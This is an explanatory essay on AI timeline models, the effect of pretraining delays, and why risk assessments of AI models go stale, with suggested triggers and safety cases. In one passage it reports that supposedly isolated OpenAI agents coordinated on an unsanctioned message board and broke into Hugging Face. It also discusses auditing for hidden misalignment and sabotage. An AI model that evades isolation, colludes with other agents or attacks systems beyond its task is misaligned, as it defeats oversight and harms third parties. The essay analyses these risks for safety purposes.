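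The project's forecasters had become unhappy with relying on time horizons for this reason. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, added two other ways to date the Automated Coder, one based on AI companies' revenue and one on coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers. They also describe a version of the uplift method with only three parameters:

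$$U(t) = 1 + (U_0 - 1)\,2^{t/D}.$$

Kokotajlo's medians were a current uplift $U_0$ of 2, a doubling time $D$ of five months, and an uplift of 20 for an Automated Coder. The uplift's excess over 1 has to grow 19-fold, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and puts the Automated Coder in May 2028. The date depends heavily on $U_0$, which nobody has measured well. A $U_0$ of 1.04, which Kokotajlo treats as roughly the lowest plausible value after METR's repeat trial with programmers, gives spring 2030. A $U_0$ of 4, the average in a survey of Anthropic's staff, gives September 2027.

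All three methods gave similar dates, which Kokotajlo found somewhat encouraging. But the same forecasters chose the parameters for every method, and the AI Futures Project acknowledges that they may have been subconsciously biased towards their existing views.

A detailed scenario can also be checked against events. In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that progress on measurable quantities had run at about 65% of the scenario's pace, which they later revised to about 75%. By August the project's estimate was 70% to 90%. The scenario also predicted that China would consolidate its AI projects by mid-2026, but the forecasters saw no sign of that.

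Then METR published its assessment of Anthropic. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculate that, if METR is right, AI was speeding up progress there by a factor of 1.7 by November. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive of their model's forecasts had given this less than a 4% chance. They then discarded every simulation that did not match the 1.7, and the remaining ones give a median date of February 2027 for a Superhuman AI Researcher. Simple extrapolations, including one of Anthropic's reported level of automation, mostly gave dates between July 2027 and mid-2028. All of the forecasters now expect the milestone in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development.

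Filtering finds the parameter values that best fit a surprising result, but it keeps the model's structure. If the structure caused the surprise, the simulations that survive filtering are wrong too. Lifland and colleagues looked for what had gone wrong but reached no firm conclusion. They give a 35% to 65% chance that AI will outperform top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks before 2028. Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, objects that METR's report concerns only the automation of AI research. Going from automated AI research to expertise in everything may require data from other fields, which can be slow to collect, and a faster pace at Anthropic is no evidence about that step.

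### METR's model with eight parameters

Thomas Kwa's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (METR, February 2026) presents a model with eight parameters, compared with 33 in the AI Futures Model. Kwa built it partly because the larger model's forecast depends heavily on one parameter, which sets how quickly successive doublings of the time horizon get easier. According to Kwa, changing that parameter could move the predicted arrival of the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049.

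Let $L$ be human research labour, $C$ compute, $S$ software efficiency and $f$ the share of AI research tasks that AI can do. Then

$$\frac{dS}{dt} = \left(\frac{L}{1-f}\right)^{\alpha} C^{\zeta}\, S^{1-\beta}, \qquad f = \sigma\big(v\,(\log CS - \log E)\big).$$

In the equation on the left, people work only on the tasks that AI can't do. If AI can do half of them, each remaining task gets twice as many people, so the equation divides by $1-f$. The exponents $\alpha$ (unrelated to the $\alpha$ for shrinking doublings) and $\zeta$ set how much research gains from more labour and more compute. In the middle of Kwa's ranges, $\alpha$ is about 0.2. Raising automation from 50% to 99% then puts 50 times as many people on each remaining task, but makes research only 2.2 times as fast. The exponent $\beta$ makes improvements harder to find as software gets better. If $\beta$ is 0.5, software that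 is 100 times as efficient needs ten times as much research to keep improving at the same percentage rate.

The equation on the right gives the share of tasks AI can do at a given level of effective compute, $CS$. $E$ is the level at which AI can do half of the tasks, and $v$ sets how quickly the share rises from there. Going from 50% to 99% requires effective compute to grow by a factor of $99^{1/v}$. Kwa's range for $1/v$ is 1.5 to 4.2, so the factor could be anywhere from about 1,000 to about 240 million.

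The model's median date for 99% automation is in 2032, and much of that result comes from a few assumptions. Kwa assumes that in January 2026 software efficiency is growing fivefold a year and compute 2.6-fold, so effective compute is growing 13-fold. If that pace continued, the middle values for $v$ and for current automation would give 99% automation in autumn 2031. The rest of the model moves the date by only about a year, because harder problems and, from about 2030, slower growth in compute roughly offset the faster research that automation brings.

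Kwa left out time horizons and research taste as a separate skill. In this model, automation approaches 100% without reaching it, and extra work on automated tasks can't make up for a shortage of work on the others. These choices mostly push the date later, while the formula for combining labour and compute pushes it earlier. Kwa concludes that the larger model's results are fairly robust to simplification. The small model's dates are similar to the larger model's December 2025 forecasts, although the milestones differ. The small model can't estimate how quickly superintelligence would follow, because in the larger model that depends on research taste.

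The agreement is weaker support than it seems because Kwa took the parameter values from other timelines models and from asking around, so the two models share many guesses. Testing on old data wouldn't help much either, since AI did very little AI research before 2025. Having only eight parameters makes it easier to see which guesses matter ($\beta$ and $v$, by Kwa's analysis), but it doesn't provide the data to replace them.

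### Why a six-week delay costs two or three days

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published on 30 November 2026 by Anthropic's chief executive, announced that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. A forecaster with only a trend line cannot work out how much later dangerous capabilities will arrive as a result. Leaving the line unchanged implies that they will arrive no later, and shifting it by the length of the pretraining delay implies that they will arrive six weeks later.

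The AI Futures Model gives a median of two to three days (Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*). The project could make this estimate because in August it began to simulate the leading model's training run explicitly. Software improvements now take effect in the simulation only after a model has been trained with them.

The estimate is so short because research continues during the delay. A training run that starts in January can use everything Anthropic's researchers discover in the meantime, so it should produce a better model than a November run would have. Anthropic mainly loses the help that the new model would have given its researchers during the six weeks they have to use an older one. Suppose the new model would have made overall progress 6% faster. Six weeks without it would then slow progress by 6% of 42 days, or about 2.5 days. The 6% is only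 an illustration, and a bigger difference between the models would make the delay matter more. If Anthropic had also stopped all research, the postponement would be much closer to six weeks. Lifland thinks the estimate is slightly too low.

Amodei also proposed a waiting period before companies may use each new frontier model for AI research, and Anthropic is trying a 14-day one. In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) used the AI Futures Project's model to analyze this proposal, independently of Lifland.

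| Policy | Milestone postponed | Estimated postponement |
|---|---|---|
| One pretraining run starts six weeks late | Dangerous capabilities | 2–3 days (Lifland) |
| 14-day wait for every new model | Full automation of AI research | About 2 weeks (Lifland) |
| 14-day wait for every new model | Superintelligence | 37 days (Gould and Bostock) |
| 60-day wait for every new model | Superintelligence | 126 days (Gould and Bostock) |
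| 60- to 90-day wait for every new model | Full automation of AI research | About 2 months (Lifland) |

A 14-day wait has a larger effect than a six-week delay because it applies to every model. Each wait slows the research that produces the next model, and the losses add up. The two sets of estimates are broadly consistent, but they come from the same model of AI progress, so an error in its feedback loop would affect both.

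Nobody can directly check the estimate of two or three days, because nobody can observe what would have happened if Anthropic had started training in November. The broader conclusion, that the postponement is far shorter than six weeks, is more secure because it depends on only two of the model's assumptions, that research continues and that the older AI model is nearly as useful to researchers as the new one would have been.

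The estimate also leaves out the purpose of the delay. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes a passage in which Amodei says the main aims are better security for the model's weights and better alignment. Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The pause can substantially affect Anthropic's position in the race even if dangerous capabilities arrive almost as soon as before.

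### When simple methods forecast better

The M-competitions, forecasting contests that Spyros Makridakis began in 1982, provide more general evidence. Contestants forecast large collections of mostly economic and business data. In the early rounds, simple methods such as exponential smoothing did about as well as sophisticated ones. The winner in 2018 combined exponential smoothing with a neural network, while entries that used only machine learning did poorly. In 2020 the task was to forecast Walmart's sales, and machine learning methods won, with tens of thousands of related series to learn from.

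Forecasters of AI progress have data on only a few dozen record-setting models, which is closer to the conditions in which simple methods do well. In economics, Clements and Hendry's simpler model also forecast British earnings more accurately than the uncorrected fuller one, and in Pesaran and Timmermann's simulations, estimating the date of a break helped mainly when the break was large. Extra parameters seem to improve forecasts when the change is large or the data are plentiful.

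Long-range AI forecasts have a mixed record. The AI Futures Project thinks that the old method of extrapolating computing power until it matches the human brain has done surprisingly well. Shane Legg has used it since 2001 to give a 50% chance of human-level AI by 2028. Tom Davidson's much more detailed model originally gave a date of 2040, but newer figures for compute and algorithms move its dates to the late 2020s or early 2030s. The model's inputs were further off than its structure. The simple method's record is somewhat worse than this comparison suggests, because Hans Moravec also used it in 1988 and predicted human-level AI by 2010.

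Contests like these reward accurate predictions of what actually happens, so they can't show which model would best predict the effect of a policy nobody has tried.

### When to hold something fixed

A forecaster can decide whether to hold a quantity fixed by comparing two errors. Let $\Delta$ be the amount by which the quantity will change over the forecast period, and let $s$ be the standard error with which the forecaster can estimate that change. Holding the quantity fixed adds $\Delta^2$ to its expected squared error, and estimating the change without bias adds $s^2$. So holding it fixed is more accurate when

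$$|\Delta| < s.$$

Since $\Delta$ is unknown, the forecaster has to judge its likely size from past changes or from known plans.

The record score on the Epoch Capabilities Index has been rising by about 15 points a year. If we expect that pace to change by about 2 points a year, and the data let us estimate the change only to within 4, it is better to assume the pace stays at 15, because the error in the estimate could be larger than the change itself. If there is reason to expect a change of 7, about as large as the one in 2024, it is better to estimate the change and include it in the forecast.

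The forecast period matters too. In Kwa's model, compute grows 2.6-fold a year until 2029, so a forecast for 2027 can use a constant growth rate, but one for the end of 2032 can't safely do so. Over three years, compute would grow about 18-fold at 2.6-fold a year, but only 8-fold at twofold a year.

The forecaster should then check whether the decision depends on the choice of model. A pace of 15 points a year takes the ECI record from 174 in November 2026 to 189 in November 2027. If a company plans to tighten its security once the record reaches 185, its plan for November 2027 would change only if the pace fell below 11 points a year, so a more elaborate model is probably not worth building. If the threshold is 190, a pace just one point a year faster would change the plan. In that case, the company should prepare for both outcomes, even if holding the pace fixed gives the smaller expected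 error.

If a decision would change a quantity, a model that holds the quantity fixed leaves out that effect. A regulator comparing waiting periods, for example, needs a model, even a crude one, in which research depends on the AI systems that researchers are allowed to use. The AI Futures Project holds policy fixed in its own dates, which since August have been forecasts of what happens if development goes as fast as is technically feasible.

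The hardest cases are quantities that matter a great deal but that nobody can estimate. One is whether doublings of the time horizon get easier, which could move the forecast for the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049. Setting the rate at zero and setting it at 10% are both guesses, and existing data can't settle which is closer. A forecaster should publish the date under each assumption, because someone planning for the 2030s needs to know how far apart the dates can be.

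## Risk assessments that hold the world fixed

Companies usually assess a model's risks shortly before or after they release it. The assessment describes the model with the tools, users and defences of that date, but people may keep using the model for years. In that time, most of the other things that determine how much harm it does can change, even if its weights, the numbers that training produced, stay the same.

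### One model on three dates

Consider criminals who use a model to break into computer systems. The expected number of successful attacks in month $t$ is

$$R(t) = P(t)\,q(t)\,c(t)\,g(t)\,\big(1 - d(t)\big).$$

Here $P$ is the number of would-be attackers who can use the model, and $q$ is the share of them who attempt an attack in a given month. The model's ability, $c$, is the chance that an attempt with release-day tools would succeed against an undefended target. Better tools multiply that chance by $g$, and defences stop a share $d$ of the attacks that would otherwise succeed. The values below are invented.

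| | Release day | After 6 months | After 18 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Would-be attackers with access, $P$ | 1,000 | 2,000 | 3,000 |
| Share who try each month, $q$ | 2% | 3% | 1% |
| Success with release-day tools, $c$ | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| Gain from better tools, $g$ | 1 | 2 | 2.5 |
| Share stopped by defences, $d$ | 50% | 60% | 90% |
| **Successful attacks per month** | **0.5** | **2.4** | **0.4** |

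The release-day figure is almost five times too low after six months and slightly too high after eighteen. Only $c$, the factor that a capability test measures, stays constant.

The lower rate at the end does not make up for the peak. If the rate moves in a straight line between the three dates, there are about 25 successful attacks in eighteen months, compared with nine if the release-day rate had held. If one success in a hundred is a catastrophe, the release-day assessment gives a 9% chance of at least one over the period, but the true chance is 22%.

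### What moves each factor

Users get more out of a model as they write better prompts, connect it to better software and give it longer to think. On Jaffe and Sherburn's benchmark of research skill, Claude Opus 5.0's compute multiplier was more than twice as high at its highest reasoning setting as at its lowest, with the same weights. An assessor can test a model with the best tools available on release day, but not with tools people build later.

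Even release-day ability can be hard to measure. In June 2026, METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks before release and could not put an upper bound on what the model could do. The results were consistent with a roughly on-trend advance, and a small amount of further evidence from Anthropic supported this. METR concluded that the model probably could not fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks. When the tasks are too easy to establish an upper bound, the assessment depends more on the trend continuing.

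Access tends to get cheaper. Epoch AI found in March 2025 that the price of a given level of performance was falling between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the task. That October, it estimated that the best open-weight models were about three months behind the frontier on average. Once an open-weight model matches the assessed model, a company's account bans and filters no longer stop anyone determined to use that level of ability, so $P$ rises while $d$ falls. The number of attempts also depends on earlier results, because a well-publicised success attracts imitators and a long run of failures puts people off.

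Defences can improve, but they can also have unnoticed holes. In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic disclosed a gap in its misuse classifiers, the programs that screen for dangerous requests, that had lasted eleven months. According to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the discovery led the company to worsen its earlier rating for help with known chemical and biological weapons. The earlier assessment had used too high a value for $d$ from the start.

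Misalignment, an AI system's pursuit of aims its developers did not intend, can cause harm without any human attacker. The number of attempts then depends on how many copies are running and how often they misbehave, and copies can influence each other. In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR found in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026) that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on an unsanctioned message board and that about 700 joined the attack. Testing one agent at a time could not have revealed this coordination. The break-in also happened during testing, so an assessment that covers only the period after release would have missed it.

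Measured misalignment can rise even if a model stays the same, because auditors get better at finding it. EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, predicted that newer audits would reveal more misbehaviour in old models, and found support for this in Anthropic's published model cards. Anthropic's risk ratings have risen too. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) called the risk from the company's summer 2025 models very low but not fully negligible. In August 2026 Anthropic moved its rating for misalignment from "very low" to "low". The two ratings cover different models, so they don't show that any one model became more dangerous.

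### Whether adaptation comes in time

A company that releases a model and relies on society to adapt is betting that $d$ will rise soon enough. There are good reasons to make that bet in some cases. Defenders can use the same model to find and repair weaknesses, and they can often get it before attackers do. Governments and companies can prepare during what the policy researcher Helen Toner has called an "adaptation buffer", the interval between an ability's first appearance and its wide availability. A company that hosts its own model can still add filters or withdraw it after release. Holding a model back delays its benefits, including better defences, and prevents everyone from learning how it behaves in ordinary use.

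The Hugging Face incident supports both sides. According to X-Risk Daily's *X-Risk Weekly* (2026), OpenAI announced on 18 August that it would slow its model development while it overhauled its research and training systems. That is a substantial adaptation within about a month, but it came after an attack that had taken officials by surprise. Learning from the first failure may be acceptable if that failure is a stolen database, but not if it is a pandemic.

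Defence can also be slow for reasons that have little to do with AI. A model may find a software flaw in minutes, while a hospital with old equipment takes years to install the repair. Faster AI progress also shortens the buffer before open-weight models match today's frontier. If open-weight developers always stay four points behind on the Epoch Capabilities Index, they reach today's frontier in about three months when progress is 15 points a year, and in less than two months when it is 29.

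In the example, defences that stopped 90% of attacks by month six instead of month eighteen would have cut the peak from 2.4 attacks a month to 0.6. Whether to rely on adaptation therefore depends on how fast a specific defence can reach the people who need it, compared with how fast access will spread. The case for relying on it is strongest where the early harms are small enough to learn from, and weakest for an open-weight release that could contribute to a mass-casualty attack, since nobody can recall the weights.

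### Marginal risk and its baseline

Developers often ask how much risk a release adds to what already exists, which they call its marginal risk. If criminals can already download an equally capable model, releasing another may add almost no risk.

A sound argument for this comparison is that refusing to release a model whose abilities are freely available elsewhere gives up the model's benefits without making anyone safer. The comparison also focuses attention on a release's new abilities, where safeguards can do the most good.

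The trouble is that each release becomes part of the baseline for the next one. Suppose the chance of a catastrophe is 1% a year, every release raises it by a fifth, and every developer accepts any release that raises it by less than a quarter. Each release passes. After ten of them the risk is

$$1\% \times 1.2^{10} = 6.2\%.$$

Under a rule that total risk must not double from a fixed baseline, the fourth release would have failed. The releases can come from different companies, none of which has to do anything that looks reckless. Each company can truthfully say that its own model made little difference.

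The comparison can also wrongly hold competitors fixed. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 allowed the company to adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. The conditions included publicly acknowledging the adjustment and checking that it would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. If rivals have similar clauses, one company relaxing its requirements can help justify another doing the same.

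One remedy is to report marginal risk alongside total risk. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, notes that Anthropic's August report covers both. Anthropic's February report defined absolute risk as the danger the industry would pose if every developer had models and practices like Anthropic's. Under that definition, a company can't excuse itself by pointing to worse competitors, but the assessment leaves out what those competitors actually do. METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025) describes a plan to assess each company as a whole and combine the results into a public assessment of the industry.

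### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

In a February 2026 report, Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6 posed a very low risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research in any field. It reasoned that the model could not replace the company's entry-level researchers, and that AI research would give early warning of similar abilities in other fields. The model had saturated most of the company's tests of autonomy, so the main evidence was a survey of 16 employees.

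METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (May 2026) agreed that the risk was very low but found the report's evidence inadequate. That evidence included a survey that asked 16 people whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools. The lowest available answer was a chance below 50%, so the result would have looked just as reassuring if all 16 had thought the chance was 40%.

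Five employees initially gave a higher answer. Anthropic questioned only those five again, which could have pushed the results towards low risk. Four then agreed that the chance was below 50%, and the fifth never answered directly. METR objected that the original report had counted the missing answer as a "no". METR also doubts that people can judge how much a model they have barely used would improve with better tools.

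Anthropic had treated the absence of full automation as enough to rule out the danger. METR's most important objection was that AI could speed up progress dramatically long before full automation. For example, AI might write all the code, run the experiments and analyse the results while people still chose the direction of the research. METR's autumn assessment of Anthropic supports this, since it found that the pace of progress had roughly doubled without full automation.

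METR accepted the February report's conclusion because of evidence gathered after the model's release. METR's own tests had shown limits, and months of public use had produced no credible reports of Opus 4.6 automating a dangerous field of research. In its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), completed earlier that year, METR was also confident partly because weeks of deployment had passed without a major incident.

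This kind of evidence is strong for broad capabilities but weak for rare accidents. Many thousands of people tried to get useful work out of Opus 4.6, so if it could automate a whole field, someone would probably have found out. But even assuming that accidents happen at a constant average rate, $T$ months without one rule out, with 95% confidence, only rates above about $3/T$ a month. Three months without an accident are therefore compatible with a rate of almost one a month. This evidence is also unavailable on release day, or for a model that only the company's staff can use.

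In its November review of the August report, METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low, though it thought Anthropic had plausibly crossed its early-warning threshold by then. The two judgements are compatible because the threshold is meant to be crossed before the danger arrives. According to Brinsa, the private version of the report gave a central estimate of the speed-up just below two and added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than the published "less than two".

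METR's October review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), had a narrower basis because it relied only on Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic could veto publication but made no redactions. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, summarizes the review as questioning the methodology but affirming that the risk is low.

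The reviews also take time. METR's November review came sixteen weeks after 15 July, which amounts to about nine points of progress on Anthropic's capability index at the recent pace of 29 points a year. The August report itself disclosed an unreleased model more capable than Mythos 5, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2* (2026).

### How the structure of a model changes its answer

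Better estimates of each factor won't help if the model that combines them leaves out time. Joseph Carlsmith's influential 2021 report on AI catastrophe multiplies the probabilities of six steps, each conditional on the ones before, and the product doesn't depend on when anything happens.

An essay written for an Open Philanthropy contest on AI risk kept Carlsmith's steps but gave each one a duration. The original model covers only whether all the steps to an AI catastrophe happen. The revised version includes the chance that alignment is solved first, or that an unrelated catastrophe such as an asteroid impact happens first. A spreadsheet simulates this thousands of times, using values from a 2022 survey of people concerned with AI risk, and records which outcome comes first. The estimated risk of catastrophe from out-of-control AI falls from 9.8% to 6.7%, because something else happens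 first in about a third of the simulated futures that would have ended in such a catastrophe.

The estimated risk was bound to fall, because adding competitors to a race can only take wins away from the original runner. The simulation contributes an estimate of the size of the fall, which depends on generous assumptions. The model treats alignment as a single discovery that permanently cuts the risk to zero, which its author concedes is unrealistic. The simulation may also count future alignment work twice, because survey respondents may already have allowed for it when they estimated the chance of catastrophe.

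Faster AI progress need not change the odds in this race between catastrophe and alignment. If AI halves the time to both, whichever would have come first still does. The danger grows only if capabilities speed up more than safety research does.

EleutherAI models AI development as a process with no endpoint. The model divides the AI labour that builds new AI systems into a cooperative pool, which helps people oversee later systems, and an uncooperative pool, which makes oversight harder. Each pool tends to produce more of its own kind. Cooperative work also accidentally produces some uncooperative behaviour, which EleutherAI calls leakage, and monitors find and correct part of it. With the central settings, about 25% of AI labour ends up uncooperative, well above the 10% that EleutherAI treats as high risk.

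A much simpler version shows how the balance works. Let $u$ be the uncooperative share, and suppose that in each generation a share $\ell$ of cooperative labour leaks and a share $r$ of uncooperative labour gets corrected. The two flows balance when

$$\ell\,(1-u) = r\,u, \qquad \text{so} \qquad u = \frac{\ell}{\ell + r}.$$

If correction is three times as fast as leakage, $u$ is 25%. Halving the leakage reduces $u$ to 14%. In EleutherAI's full model, the same change reduces $u$ to just under 10%, probably because cooperative AI also builds the monitors, so correction improves as the uncooperative pool shrinks. Making detection and repair three to six times as effective would also bring $u$ below 10%.

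This structure can make the outlook worse as well as better. Success in one generation lasts only if the monitors keep up in the next. Failure can also be quick. In EleutherAI's median failing run, the uncooperative share passes 20% about 1.4 years after AI labour doubles the speed of AI development. In the fastest runs, this takes about five months.

The numbers are unreliable because EleutherAI treats all misbehaviour as self-propagating, which it says is not true today, and holds leakage constant even though developers might learn to reduce it. It also found that every good path has a bad one that looks almost the same, so observed misbehaviour is only a partial warning. Its most useful suggestion is to keep old models and audits, because running new audits on old models shows how much the original audits missed.

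### Expiry dates, triggers and safety cases

The simplest remedy for an ageing risk assessment is an expiry date. Suppose the people responsible for the model in the first example will tolerate one successful attack a month. The rate starts at 0.5 and reaches 2.4 after six months, which is growth of about 30% a month if it is steady. It passes the limit after

$$\frac{\ln 2}{\ln 1.3} \approx 2.6 \text{ months},$$

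or about eleven weeks. The replacement has to be ready by then. METR began its review of the February report on 6 March and delivered finished versions on 27 April, more than seven weeks later. If the rate grew twice as fast in logarithmic terms, the assessment would expire in under six weeks, before a review of that length was complete.

A retest trigger replaces the date with an event. Companies have used or proposed several kinds, and each would miss something.

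| Trigger | Example | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Time since the last report | Anthropic publishes a risk report every three to six months | Changes between reports, which get larger as progress speeds up |
| More effective compute | Google DeepMind's May 2024 framework aimed to test after every sixfold increase | Cheaper access, weaker defences and rivals' releases |
| Accumulated improvements | Anthropic's October 2024 policy called for a new assessment after six months' worth of fine-tuning and similar methods | A sudden gain, or tools that outsiders build in private |
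| Faster progress | Anthropic's current policy has a threshold at twice the earlier pace | A dangerous ability that arrives at the normal pace |
| A serious incident | OpenAI slowed development after the Hugging Face attack | The first incident, and any harm that nobody detects |
| A new model outside the stated scope | Anthropic's 2025 pilot report covered future models within set limits | Changes in the world around a model that stays in scope |

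Combining triggers closes some of the gaps, because a calendar limits how long any change can go unnoticed and event triggers catch large changes sooner. But none of the six would reliably respond to a fall in $d$, so a company also has to monitor its assumptions directly. It could measure every week how many known attacks its filters stop, with statistical alarms to flag a decline, and have outsiders attack the filters with new methods. Regular tests of that kind might have found Anthropic's eleven-month gap much earlier. For misuse, the company could also track the price of equivalent models and the success rate with the best public tools.

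These measurements can serve as evidence in a safety case, which is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The misalignment section of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) has this form, with eight main claims. One supporting claim is that experience with earlier models makes severe hidden misalignment unlikely in the current ones. The report also lists as a limitation that capabilities and propensities might change suddenly with scale. An updated safety case would account for this limitation. If a new model behaved very differently from earlier ones, the claim about experience would no longer hold, and every conclusion that relied on it would be suspended until someone found other support for it.

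Someone must also decide what happens when a trigger fires. According to Mowshowitz, the policy advocate Nathan Calvin objects that the third version of Anthropic's policy drops the company's unilateral commitments to slow or stop if it can't give enough assurance about risk. Amodei defends the change as necessary flexibility. A fixed commitment can force a costly pause because of a poor measurement, and the pause may achieve little if competitors carry on. But if nothing happens when an assessment expires, the company can keep relying on it by default.

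An expiry date on a risk assessment does little for an open-weight model, because the developer cannot withdraw the model once its weights are public. Before publishing the weights, the developer has to estimate the highest risk the model will reach over its lifetime, including the risk from using it with tools that don't exist yet.
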